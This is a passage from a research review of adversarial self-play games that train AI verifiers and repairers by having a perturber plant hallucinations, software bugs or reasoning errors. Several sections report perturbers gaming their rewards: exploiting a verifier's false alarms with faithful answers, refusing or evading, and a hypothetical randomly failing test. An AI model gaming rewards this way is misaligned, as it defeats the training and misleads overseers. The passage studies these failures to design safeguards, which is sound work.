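Yang and colleagues adapted this learnability reward from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which one model writes programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that each puzzle is valid and each solution is right. Hallucination Self-Play keeps the reward but has no check as reliable as the interpreter.

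### True claims labelled false

When Yang and colleagues used this reward alone, the perturber could earn it by writing faithful answers. The verifier correctly found nothing wrong with them, but the game counted each verdict as a missed error.

Giving no reward for claims that are never caught should provide some protection, since a perfect verifier would never flag a faithful claim. But real verifiers raise false alarms, and a faithful claim that is wrongly flagged one time in ten earns the perturber as much as a real error that is caught one time in ten. The perturber is therefore rewarded for finding the verifier's false alarms as well as its blind spots. These faithful claims enter the training data labelled as hallucinations, so training rewards the verifier for repeating its false alarms and makes them worse.

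### Two gates and a penalty

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues added two tests, which they call gates. A claim can earn the learnability reward only if it passes at least one of them:

- **Missing answer:** the claim doesn't contain the known answer to the question. A program searches for the exact words, and the base model checks for other names for the same thing.
- **New entity:** the claim contains a named entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages. A language-processing model from the software library spaCy identifies the entities, which include dates and numbers as well as names.

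The perturber then learned another shortcut, which was to refuse or give an empty answer. Such a response passes the missing-answer gate because it doesn't contain the known answer, but it claims nothing false. Yang and colleagues gave these responses a reward of −1, using keywords to find refusals and the base model to find evasive answers. In their example, the question is when a certain English chemist died. Naming William Crookes without giving a year is evasive, while giving 1905 as the year he died is a proper hallucination.

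Both gates can be wrong because they check for signs of a hallucination instead of testing whether the source supports the claim. Suppose the source says that William Crookes, born in June 1832, discovered thallium in 1861, that Claude-Auguste Lamy discovered it independently in 1862, and that Crookes died in April 1919.

If the question is "Who discovered thallium?" and the known answer is "William Crookes", the claim "Claude-Auguste Lamy discovered thallium" passes the missing-answer gate. The game would label the claim a hallucination even though the source supports it.

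If the question is when Crookes died, the claim "Crookes died in 1919, aged 86" contains the known answer, and his age follows from his dates of birth and death. But "86" isn't in the source, so the claim would probably pass the new-entity gate and get the same wrong label.

The gates can also reject real errors. "Crookes, who died in 1919, discovered thallium together with Lamy" contradicts the source, but it gets no reward because it contains the known answer and no new entity. The ultrasound error has no new entity either. Training therefore does little to encourage errors that keep the right answer but misstate how facts are related. In RAGTruth, though, made-up additions were more common than contradictions, so the new-entity gate at least targets a common kind of error.

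Yang and colleagues tested the safeguards on 500 held-out examples. They counted the claims that earned a positive reward, which are the ones the verifier would train on, and read ten responses from each version by hand:

| Safeguards | Claims kept | Average reward of kept claims | Real hallucinations in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and penalty | 91 | 0.288 | 9 |
| Gates only | 277 | 0.333 | 7 |
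| Penalty only | 500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Neither | 500 | 1.000 | 0 |

Even with ten responses per version, the difference between nine and zero is convincing evidence that the gates matter. The evidence for the penalty is weaker, because the difference between nine and seven could easily be chance. Nine out of ten is also compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the share of wrong labels in the full version is uncertain. The paper doesn't report how well a verifier performs after training without the gates.

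The average reward of 1.000 is odd because the published formula can't exceed 0.9. The term 1 − s equals 1.000 when the verifier never catches anything, but the published formula has a rule that sets the reward to zero in such cases. If the experiment did leave out that rule, it rewarded faithful answers more than the published formula would.

The figure of 0.288 implies that the verifier already caught the kept claims about 71% of the time, so most of the errors it trained on were not especially hard to detect.

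### How the verifier learns

The verifier has two versions, both trained first on human labels from RAGTruth. The direct version lists the unsupported passages, while the reasoning version explains its judgement first. RAGTruth contains no explanations to imitate, so Yang and colleagues had the base model write several for each example and kept those that identified every passage people had marked.

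During the game, the verifier receives a reward of 1 if its overall verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. It gets no reward for locating the error, because the perturber is too small to mark its own errors reliably. The previous verifier scores the perturber's claims, and only claims that receive a positive reward go into the training data.

The other half of the data consists of faithful answers, which the base model writes under instructions to keep strictly to the passages. Yang and colleagues don't use the known answers as faithful examples, because these are only a few words long and the verifier could recognise them by their length. They do use them to filter the base model's answers, but an answer can contain the right year and still add an unsupported detail, so some hallucinations are probably labelled as faithful. They call the remaining noise acceptable but don't measure it.

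The two halves also come from different instructions, which may leave differences in style. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy such data can be to classify. Its trained verifier reached an F1 score of 99.6 on hallucinations that a model had written on request, but only 66 to 67 on two collections of natural ones. Wrong labels did less damage, lowering F1 by about three points when 15% of the training labels were wrong. They may do more harm in Hallucination Self-Play, because the perturber earns reward for producing them.

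Yang and colleagues describe the method as working without external supervision. This is true in that no stronger model supplies explanations or labels, but the verifier starts from human labels, and the missing-answer gate depends on HotpotQA's answers.

### Results on natural errors

The main test uses natural errors from RAGTruth. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that a good score on artificial hallucinations may not carry over to natural ones.

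The second test is LLM-AggreFact, a set of 11 fact-checking tasks introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). Yang and colleagues used the version that Seo and colleagues cleaned. The two tests calculate F1 differently, so their scores aren't comparable.

| Test and verifier | Before the game | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 78.9 | 80.5 | not run | not run |
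| RAGTruth, Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 77.3 | 78.4 | not run | not run |
| RAGTruth, Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 67.4 | 72.9 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| LLM-AggreFact, Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 | not reported |

Every verifier improved, but the direct versions gained little. The paper emphasises that the reasoning version nearly matched GPT-4o, which scored 74.5 when it also reasoned first. However, the direct version of the same Qwen model had scored 78.9 before playing the game. Reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's human labels, without a perturber, brought the reasoning version only to 70.1, which is better evidence that the game helped.

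The reasoning version improved most on a task it hadn't practised. The game used only question answering, where the model's F1 rose from 68.0 to 71.1 over three rounds. On descriptions of businesses written from structured records, its F1 rose from 68.5 to 81.4.

Some of that larger gain came from flagging more texts. Recall on the business descriptions rose from 55.1% to 77.2%, while the share of alarms that were correct fell from 90.6% to 86.1%. About 69% of these descriptions in RAGTruth contain a hallucination, so an alarm is likely to be correct even if the verifier is not very discerning. If the test set has the same proportion, false alarms rose from about 12% of the clean descriptions to about 27%. The verifier did get better at telling hallucinated descriptions from clean ones, but the F1 score obscures the increase in false alarms.

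The LLM-AggreFact result is less certain. The cleaned set contains about 980 statements, so a gain of 1.9 points corresponds to roughly 19 of them. The final score of 84.4 was below the 86.4 of FaithLens, a specialised verifier trained on a stronger model's explanations.

A second experiment on LLM-AggreFact tested whether the perturber needs to learn. With a frozen perturber and the same total amount of training, the verifier scored 83.3 after one round, half a point below the full game. After two rounds it fell to 73.6, while the full game reached 84.4. That drop is much too large to dismiss as a few unlucky statements, though a repeat run would make the result more secure.

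Yang and colleagues conclude that the later gains come from the perturber's improvement. Wrong labels may also help explain the drop, as they might in Self-Play Critic's failed second round. Faithful claims that passed a gate by mistake can stay in the training data after the real errors have become too easy to earn a reward. Checking a sample of the second-round data by hand would show whether this happened.

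### A similar loop over image captions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, used a similar contest between two models to build a test, without training either model. They started with long image captions that people had corrected. Gemini-3-Flash changed details such as colours, numbers and positions, and GPT-5.2 tried to spot the changes from the text alone. The team removed the errors GPT-5.2 caught and told Gemini what had made them noticeable, so that it could plant errors that were harder to spot in the next round.

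The loop made the errors harder to find for about two rounds. When GPT-5.2 had to locate them with the image available, its F1 score fell from 0.63 before any filtering to 0.48 after one round and 0.43 after two, and a third round didn't change it. Its recall fell from 0.75 to 0.52 over the same rounds, so having fewer errors to find doesn't fully explain the lower score. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, levelled off at the same point.

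One likely reason for the plateau is that the detector had no image. Once the remaining changes all read naturally, the detector could give Gemini little more useful feedback. The verifier in Hallucination Self-Play has the source document and keeps learning, so its game doesn't have this limit.

Even the filtered errors were far easier to locate than natural ones. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural errors, but it had written the captions containing the natural errors and may have been repeating its own misperceptions. GPT-5.4, which hadn't written the captions, had a similar gap, scoring 0.45 and 0.07. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of error, so the planted errors were useful for comparing models, but scores on them greatly overstated how many natural errors the models would find.

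## Bug injection and repair in software

Software allows a more direct validity check than the gates in Hallucination Self-Play. A unit test runs part of a program and compares the result with the one a programmer expects. If a test passed before the perturber changed the code and fails afterwards, the change broke something. The check takes little compute and works on programs far too large for one person to read.

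Most of these games pair the model that plants bugs with a model that repairs the code instead of judging it. The same tests can grade both the bug and the repair, so both models get an automatic reward.

### What tests miss

A failing test confirms that an error exists, but passing tests don't show that the code is correct. For example, a contributor to pytest, a popular tool for testing Python code, changed how it recognises a certain kind of folder, and the change passed review. Twenty-three days later, users reported that it failed with conda, a widely used package manager that didn't create the file pytest now looked for. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 212 cases in which one change introduced a defect and a later change repaired it. The median time between the two changes was 88 days. In 129 cases, the test that later exposed the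 defect failed because the code gave a wrong result rather than crashing.

Bugs that a project's tests miss are common. For *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues took 20 software projects as they stood at the start of 2025, with all their tests passing. They identified 2,457 bugs already present that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since they rejected 12 of the 100 they checked by hand. Tests can also be too shallow. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) describes 98 programs written by language models that all used a wrong statistical model. Their tests flagged none of them because the programs ran and returned usable numbers.

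A validity check based on tests keeps only the bugs that some test can catch. It discards the rest as harmless, even though reviewers are most useful for finding bugs that tests miss.

### BugLab: choosing a bug from a menu

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, an early version of the game that used small neural networks instead of large language models. The perturber reads a Python function and picks one change from a fixed list. It can substitute another variable, swap two arguments, replace an operator such as `<` with `>`, or replace a simple value such as `0` or `True`. The verifier then either locates a bug and proposes a repair, or reports that there is no bug. The perturber learns to pick the changes that the verifier handles worst. Training also includes the unaltered functions.

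The main test used 2,374 small bugs that developers had made and later fixed. A verifier trained on randomly chosen changes located and repaired 21.2% of them, and one trained against the learning perturber located and repaired 24.2%. Adding harmless variations of the code, such as renamed variables, raised this to 26.4%. The same verifier located and repaired 70.3% of randomly planted bugs, so the developers' bugs were much harder.

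Finding a bug was also much harder than fixing it. This verifier located 33.5% of the natural bugs, but given the right location, it chose the right repair 72.0% of the time.

Training against a perturber that also learned made the verifier better at finding bugs but more likely to flag correct code. It accepted only 32.6% of functions whose bugs developers had fixed, compared with 47.5% for the verifier trained on random changes. When Allamanis and colleagues inspected 1,000 of its warnings about popular Python packages, 19 were real bugs.

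Some of these false alarms probably came from wrong labels, because BugLab ran no tests and counted every change as a bug. Python's `find` returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns a lower number, so changing `x.find(y) == -1` to `x.find(y) <= -1` has no effect. The verifier learned to "repair" such code anyway. The perturber's bugs were also unrepresentative, and Allamanis and colleagues describe them as "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of its bugs but 11.9% of natural ones, while wrong comparisons made up 7.4% of its bugs and 17.1% of natural ones.

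### Self-Play SWE-RL: one model breaks and repairs whole projects

Running tests removes most of the harmless edits, and a language model doesn't need a menu. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei and colleagues gave both roles to one model with 32 billion parameters, using a single set of weights and different instructions. The model receives a real software project in a sealed environment, with no information about how to test it. As the perturber, it explores the project, works out how to run the tests, and submits:

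- a patch (a file of edits) that breaks the code
- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests that would expose the bug
- a list of the relevant test files, a script that runs them, and a program that reads the results

The second patch hides the bug from the project's tests, much as a natural bug might go undetected. The fixer sees the reverse of this patch, which contains the missing tests and so specifies what the code should do, and is instructed to make those tests pass.

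The validity check runs the tests several times. They must pass on the original code, and a minimum number must fail after the bug is added. Weakening the tests must make some of those failures disappear. The check then restores each changed file separately. If no failing test then passes, that file had no part in the bug, and the check rejects the whole submission. This stops the perturber from making a small bug look larger by adding irrelevant changes.

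To keep the fixer from cheating, the system also erases the project's version history, which contains the original code. It restores the original test files before grading, so editing the tests doesn't help.

The fixer earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. It usually makes eight attempts at each bug. If s is the share that succeed, the perturber earns

reward = 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and some fail

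The perturber's reward is −0.8 if all or none of the fixer's eight attempts succeed, and −1 if the bug fails the validity check. The reward is 0.775 for a bug that the fixer repairs once, 0.10 for one it repairs four times, and −0.575 for one it repairs seven times. This scheme adapts the learnability reward in Absolute Zero. Over eight attempts, the perturber does best with bugs that the fixer has about a 20% chance of repairing.

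When the fixer fails to repair a bug, the system can also use the resulting code as a new training task. These second-order bugs include the model's own mistakes, so they are partly natural errors.

### What made the self-play work

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The model also outperformed a version trained on human-written issue descriptions and tests for the same projects. The test issues were written in ordinary English, which the self-play training tasks never used, so some of the skill transferred to them.

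The perturber's instructions affected how much the fixer learned. When told only to introduce bugs, the perturber made superficial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and the fixer learned least from these. Telling the perturber to remove large pieces of code worked better, because the fixer then had to work out what the missing code did. The best results came from mixing removals with bugs made by undoing old changes in the project's history, which brought back mistakes that developers had once fixed.

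Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs, using bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the model trained with full self-play. They attribute this to the changing supply of bugs in full self-play, but that model also practised exploring projects, running tests and breaking code, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this practice from the benefit of changing bugs.

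Another result makes it less likely that well-chosen difficulty was the reason. The results were almost as good when the perturber's reward depended only on whether a bug was valid, not on how often the fixer succeeded, so the adversarial part of the reward contributed very little in this experiment. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the perturber much.

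Wei and colleagues point out that a more capable perturber could write a test that fails at random, with the probability set to give the perturber the best reward, and the fixer could learn nothing from it. Requiring tests to give the same result every time wouldn't fully prevent this, because a test could pass or fail depending on a scrambled version of the fixer's code. The perturber could also keep making one narrow kind of problem harder, such as multiplying ever longer numbers. They didn't report seeing either strategy, but they recommend keeping the perturber close to its original instructions and to real code instead of training it towards its best strategy.

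### Anchored Self-Play: keeping bugs realistic

Tests can show that an edit breaks a program, but not that anyone would make such a mistake. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the perturber may edit a program freely and tests are the only source of reward. The perturber and the fixer both used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on short Python tasks. The perturber received a reward of 1 when the fixer repaired its bug in one to three of four attempts, −0.2 when none or all of the attempts succeeded, and −1 when the bug was invalid.

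The fixer's test set had 127 new tasks, each with bugs from four sources. People created two of these sources, one by planting errors in correct solutions and the other by editing a model's wrong answers without making them right. The other two were natural errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and by a stronger model, gpt-oss-20b.

During ordinary self-play, the fixer kept getting better at repairing the perturber's bugs. Its performance on the four test sources improved at first and then declined, most clearly on the two that involved people. Choi and colleagues call this distribution drift, in which the perturber finds edits that are hard to repair but don't resemble real mistakes, and the fixer specialises in them.

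To prevent it, they collected 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, using tasks outside the test. The fixer sometimes gets a reference bug in place of a generated one. The perturber also earns a small bonus when its edit is more similar to the nearest reference bugs than its recent edits were. A separate model measures the similarity by turning each edit into a list of numbers.

| Source of the bug | Untrained | Fixer trained alone | Self-play | Anchored Self-Play |
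|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model error edited by people | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Natural error, Qwen | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Natural error, gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Anchoring helped most on natural errors. Its gain over self-play was about 16 of the 127 tasks on Qwen's errors and less than two tasks on bugs planted by people. Neither part of the method did much alone. Mixing in reference bugs brought the average to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus brought it to 30.9%.

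The table doesn't show the drift, since ordinary self-play beats the untrained model on every source. Choi and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by testing on separate tasks, which may have avoided the later decline. In a further comparison, ordinary self-play averaged 20.9% when the two roles shared weights and 19.6% when they had separate weights, both below the untrained model. This suggests that sharing weights isn't the cause of the drift. The paper doesn't explain why 20.9% is so far below the 29.1% in the table.

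The reference bugs came from the same sources as the test, which gave Anchored Self-Play an advantage over ordinary self-play. This can't fully explain its results, because the fixer trained alone used the same reference bugs and averaged only 27.9%. On DebugBench, a set of 1,340 buggy programs from other sources, Anchored Self-Play had a much smaller lead over ordinary self-play, scoring 60.3% to 58.7%.

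As few as 50 reference bugs improved the results, so anchoring needs only a small set of realistic, confirmed errors. Tests confirmed the bugs here, but such errors would be harder to get for work without tests.

### SWE-growth: a teacher separates hard bugs from hopeless ones

A fixer that fails every attempt at a bug learns nothing from it, whether the bug is just beyond its ability or impossible to repair. In an early test in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the fixer failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 bugs and succeeded every time on 3, leaving only 13 that it could learn from. Another model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once, so at least those 17 were repairable.

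They therefore added a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which doesn't change during training. The fixer they call the student and the perturber both start from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct but train separately. The perturber plants bugs in projects taken from 101 resolved software issues. A valid bug must make the chosen tests fail while other designated tests still pass. The results of four attempts by the student, and usually four by the teacher, decide what happens next:

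| Student | Teacher | Use of the bug | Perturber's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 2 or more of 4 | Student imitates the teacher's repair | 1 |
| 0 of 4 | 0 or 1 of 4 | None | 0 |
| 1 to 3 of 4 | More than the student | Reinforcement learning | 1 |
| 1 to 3 of 4 | No more than the student | None | 0 |
| 4 of 4 | Not needed | None | 0 |

After the imitation stage, the student makes new attempts to fix bugs, and the results determine which bugs are used for reinforcement learning. The perturber receives a penalty of 1 for edits that stop the project from running and 0.4 for some other invalid edits.

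The teacher's success thus gives the perturber a reason to write bugs that are repairable but that the student hasn't mastered. It should also reduce the perturber's reward for a randomly failing test, because the teacher would have no real advantage over the student there. With only four attempts each, though, the teacher would still beat the student by luck fairly often.

In a small comparison, training the perturber made its bugs easier to repair. The share that the teacher repaired in all four attempts rose from 39.1% to 60.0%, and the share that the student repaired in all four rose from 8.7% to 24.0%. The reward encourages the increase for the teacher, but the increase for the student means it gets more bugs from which it can learn nothing.

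After the warm-up and two rounds of play, the scores on SWE-bench Pro and on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, were:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs to imitate | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| Teacher | 38.5% | 42.1% |

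The third row is the most useful comparison, because there the student gets the teacher's repairs, but the gap between student and teacher isn't used to choose tasks or reward the perturber. SWE-growth solved about 13 more of SWE-bench Pro's 731 issues than that version did. Liang and colleagues tested each model three times and found the difference statistically significant, but that doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. A repeat run would be especially useful because the training was very small. In round one, the student imitated 36 recorded actions and then learned from nine groups of its own attempts.

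A teacher can help even if it is no better than the student overall. Liang and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, which solved 192 of the 731 issues, compared with 199 for the untrained student. On the 688 issues that all the models completed, training with this teacher raised the number the student solved from 195 to 208. This is encouraging for oversight, where the supervisor may be the weaker model, but a gain of 13 issues in one training run is weak evidence.

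### Repairing a known bug and noticing an unknown one

All three later games train the fixer on code that already needs repair. Wei and colleagues tell the fixer that the code fails the tests and show it which tests the code must pass. Choi and colleagues tell it that the program is buggy and include the output of the failing tests. An overseer usually has no such warning or test information, and its main job is to decide whether anything is wrong.

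The test output can make a large difference to repair. Choi and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, which they hadn't trained. It repaired 17.3% of gpt-oss-20b's natural errors without the output and 50.4% with it, even though both prompts said that the program was buggy. On bugs planted by people, it repaired 67.7% with or without the output. Tests on planted bugs alone would not have shown how much the model depended on the output.

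Patel and colleagues compared repairing a known defect with avoiding an unknown one. When the prompt described the defect, five models fixed it in 91.2% of cases on average. When the prompt described only the original task, they completed the task and avoided the defect in 19.9% of cases. That figure counts failures on the original task against the models, but even when those failures were ignored, the models passed only 27.6% of the tests for the defect on average. Avoiding a mistake while writing code also isn't the same as spotting it in finished code.

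When Claude Opus 5 was asked to review its own work, its score on the combined measure rose from 24.5% to 35.9%, but the share of cases in which it completed the original task fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. Some of its changes broke working code. A fixer trained only on broken code could have the same weakness, since its training never rewards it for leaving a program unchanged.

Searching finished code for unreported bugs is closer to an overseer's job, and current models miss most of what maintainers later fix. Paina and colleagues found that coding agents asked to audit a whole project recovered under 1% of the known bugs. When models audited a few files at a time, the best of ten recovered 20.8%. Patel and colleagues cite a best score of 20.0% on *Active-SWE* (2026), a set of 1,663 tasks in which a model must find and fix bugs without a report.

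The models in Paina and colleagues' test had low recall, but a panel of models judged 84% of their findings outside the known set to be real bugs. Local slips, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle some kinds of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. A perturber that makes one-line edits would mostly give practice with local slips. Removing code, as Wei and colleagues' perturber did, might give more practice with unhandled input.

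The same bugs could also train a verifier. A designer could show it altered and unaltered code without saying which was which, and ask whether each sample contained a bug. BugLab did this with its short functions, but none of the three later experiments did. Unaltered code is difficult to label because it may already contain bugs. Paina and colleagues found an average of about 120 bugs per project in code that passed all its tests. If such code were labelled clean, a verifier that correctly reported one of these bugs would lose reward.

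## Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

A model can also make a mistake partway through its own reasoning, and everything after that point may be wrong unless the model notices. Two experiments tried to train models to notice such mistakes by planting errors in their reasoning. Wu and colleagues used imitation and had little success on natural errors. Li and colleagues reported large gains from a game called Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP). Earlier evidence was also mixed. In George's work, o4-mini transferred its skill with planted errors to natural ones, but the open models barely did.

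### A mistake, an admission and a correction

Wu and colleagues took their idea from self-driving cars. One car trained only on good driving drifted onto the edge of its lane, because it had little guidance on how to get back. Its engineers fixed this by shifting the camera during training and teaching the car to steer back.

The equivalent for reasoning is to plant an error and teach the model to recover. A correct calculation of 1234 × 5678 includes the step "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252". In the altered version, three lines replace it:

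1. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 106252.
2. Ah! I made a mistake.
3. Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252.

The first line contains a carrying error. The leftmost column adds up to 9, but the program that plants the errors treats it as 10. The model learns to write the second and third lines but not the first, because training does not score the model's predictions of the planted error. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four such errors, and the rest were correct.

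Wu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4-by-4 Sudoku. They based the planted errors on mistakes that models made after training only on correct solutions. To test how well planted errors matched natural ones in multiplication, they collected natural errors and had the program that plants errors generate 10,000 at each step where one occurred. Those 10,000 included the exact natural error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for Gemma and 96.0% for Llama.

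That test is easier to pass than it sounds, because 10,000 tries are enough to produce almost any error confined to two neighbouring digits. For about 70% of Qwen's errors, the program had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error on each try, which is better evidence of a close match.

### Errors the models didn't notice

To test the models, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. The natural errors came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. They counted an error as recognised if the model's next line noted a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was right.

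| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even where recognition declined least, the correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. Qwen sometimes flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again. The training still raised accuracy compared with training on correct solutions alone, by roughly 10 points on Sudoku for Qwen and Llama, though not for Gemma, and by less than five points on multiplication.

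Wu and colleagues' explanation is that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones don't. The program plants errors at random steps, while a model makes them where its own calculation fails. The same pattern would appear if a model learned to admit a mistake whenever the written step differs from the one it would have written itself. This shortcut would catch nearly every planted error but miss natural ones, because there the wrong step is the one the model would have written. It would also fit the repeated wrong numbers. Wu and colleagues didn't test for this shortcut, although they suggest that the model still assigns the wrong step the highest probability.

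They did test a rival explanation, that checking a step is as hard as solving it. This is roughly true of multiplication, where the obvious way to check a sum is to add it again. It is less true of their Sudoku puzzles, where every correct move fills a cell that has only one possible number. Solving requires finding such a cell, but a move can be checked by looking at that cell alone. If the difficulty of checking were the main problem, recognition should have been better in Sudoku, but Qwen recognised only 8% of natural errors there, compared with 78% in multiplication.

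This counts against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out. Final accuracy did improve more in Sudoku for two of the three models. The Qwen model also specialises in mathematics and got 92% of the multiplications right without any practice on errors, so how hard they are to check is not the only difference between the two tasks.

Wu and colleagues briefly tried having a language model plant more realistic errors. The model often pointed out the mistake in the text or wrote something implausible, so they kept using the program instead.

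### Natural errors can be the wrong practice too

The gap may depend more on which model made the errors than on whether they were planted. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on a fixed collection of the original model's natural errors, paired with corrections. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning on the model's current errors worked much better.

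Training models to imitate planted errors can work under some conditions, however. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial maths problems, planting errors in the solutions and following each with its correction. Accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to about 94%. Each planted error was an attempt to calculate a quantity before the numbers it depended on were available, which was also the most common mistake the models made on their own.

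Ye and colleagues found no significant gain when they trained a model on correct solutions and then used the same data to adjust only a small set of added weights. Retraining the whole model worked, but it took about as much data as the original training. Wu and colleagues trained for only 10,000 steps of four examples each, so longer training might have produced a better result.

### How Guided Adversarial Self-Play works

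In GASP, one model plays both the perturber and a solver that must recover from the perturber's errors. Li and colleagues used problems from the MATH collection that the model had solved in four out of four attempts. The model writes a correct solution, and they keep the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of it. The perturber rewrites roughly the next tenth. The solver continues from there, with no instruction to look for errors. The rewards are

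solver's reward = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

perturber's reward = 1 − solver's reward

The perturber is told to write a false mathematical statement, but nothing checks that it did. Since the model reliably solves these problems unaided, a wrong answer after the edit suggests that the edit was misleading, though the inserted statement could still be true. This matters less here than in games that train a model to judge whether an error is present. The solver's reward depends only on its final answer, so it isn't penalized for accepting a correct step.

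The "guided" part is an extra term in the solver's training:

solver's objective = reinforcement learning objective + λ × log(probability of a repair)

The repair is a passage of about one to four sentences that corrects the error and returns to correct reasoning. The same model writes it when given both the original passage and the corrupted one. Training then makes the model more likely to write that repair when given only the corrupted passage. The weight λ starts at 0.04 or 0.07, depending on the model, and decreases to zero by the end of training.

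The repairs make up for the rarity of early successes. If the solver recovers with probability p, the chance of at least one success in a group of n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Li and colleagues used groups of 64 attempts, so if p were 0.1%, only about 6% of groups would contain a success. But the untrained models recovered in 12% to 15% of cases in the main test. If that rate held for every problem, nearly every group would contain a success. So the shortage must have come from particular problems, or from training problems that were harder than the test problems.

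### Large gains on other models' errors, small gains on its own

Li and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each run three times. The ranges below cover all four:

| Test on grade-school maths | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right answer despite an error planted by GPT-5 | 12–15% | 96–99% |
| Finds and explains the first error in another model's solution | 12–18% | 87–95% |
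| Corrects its own wrong solution | 0–4% | 6–11% |

The second test, which comes from *MR-GSM8K* (2023), is the most relevant to oversight. Zeng, Chen and colleagues had a model called MetaMath-7B write solutions and people mark the errors, so the errors are natural. GASP never trained the models to diagnose someone else's solution, so the result is good evidence that practice on planted errors can transfer.

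The figures of 87% to 95% cover only problems that the model solved in all four of its attempts. On the full benchmark, scores rose from 5–16% to 44–73%. The score counts only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether the models also started finding faults in correct ones.

Like Wu and colleagues' test, the third test uses the model's own errors, and the gains on it were small. The prompt includes a statement that the model's solution is incorrect, so the test measures how well the model repairs errors, not whether it would have noticed them. The test also includes problems that the model may be unable to solve, so a low score could reflect a lack of knowledge as much as a failure to apply it.

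In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to distinguish models that lack the knowledge to correct an error from models that have it but don't use it on their own answers. The same error was placed either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. If a model could correct the error in the user's message, it had the necessary knowledge. Across 14 models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference.

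Natural errors were harder to catch. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as if they were a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. An overseer usually reads someone else's work, which should make its task easier than the one Wu and colleagues set, but it could still miss errors that it would have made itself.

### Which parts of the game mattered

Li and colleagues also trained versions with one part of the game removed or replaced. These are full-benchmark results for their smallest and largest models, where "recovery" is the first test in the previous table and "diagnosis" is the second:

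| Version | Recovery, 1.5B | Diagnosis, 1.5B | Recovery, 8B | Diagnosis, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8% | 4.5% | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| No repairs to imitate | 26.3% | 11.2% | 34.4% | 28.7% |
| Perturber doesn't learn | 30.8% | 13.0% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 writes the repairs | 35.5% | 15.1% | 46.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5 plants the errors | 74.2% | 40.8% | 83.0% | 68.5% |
| Full game | 78.5% | 43.7% | 85.7% | 72.7% |

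The repairs made a very large difference. Imitating a repair is a form of supervised learning, so it is hard to credit GASP's success to reinforcement learning alone. It also mattered who wrote the repairs. Li and colleagues found that the models were much less likely to produce GPT-5's sentences than their own, and they argue that a training step achieves less when it pushes a model towards text it would rarely write.

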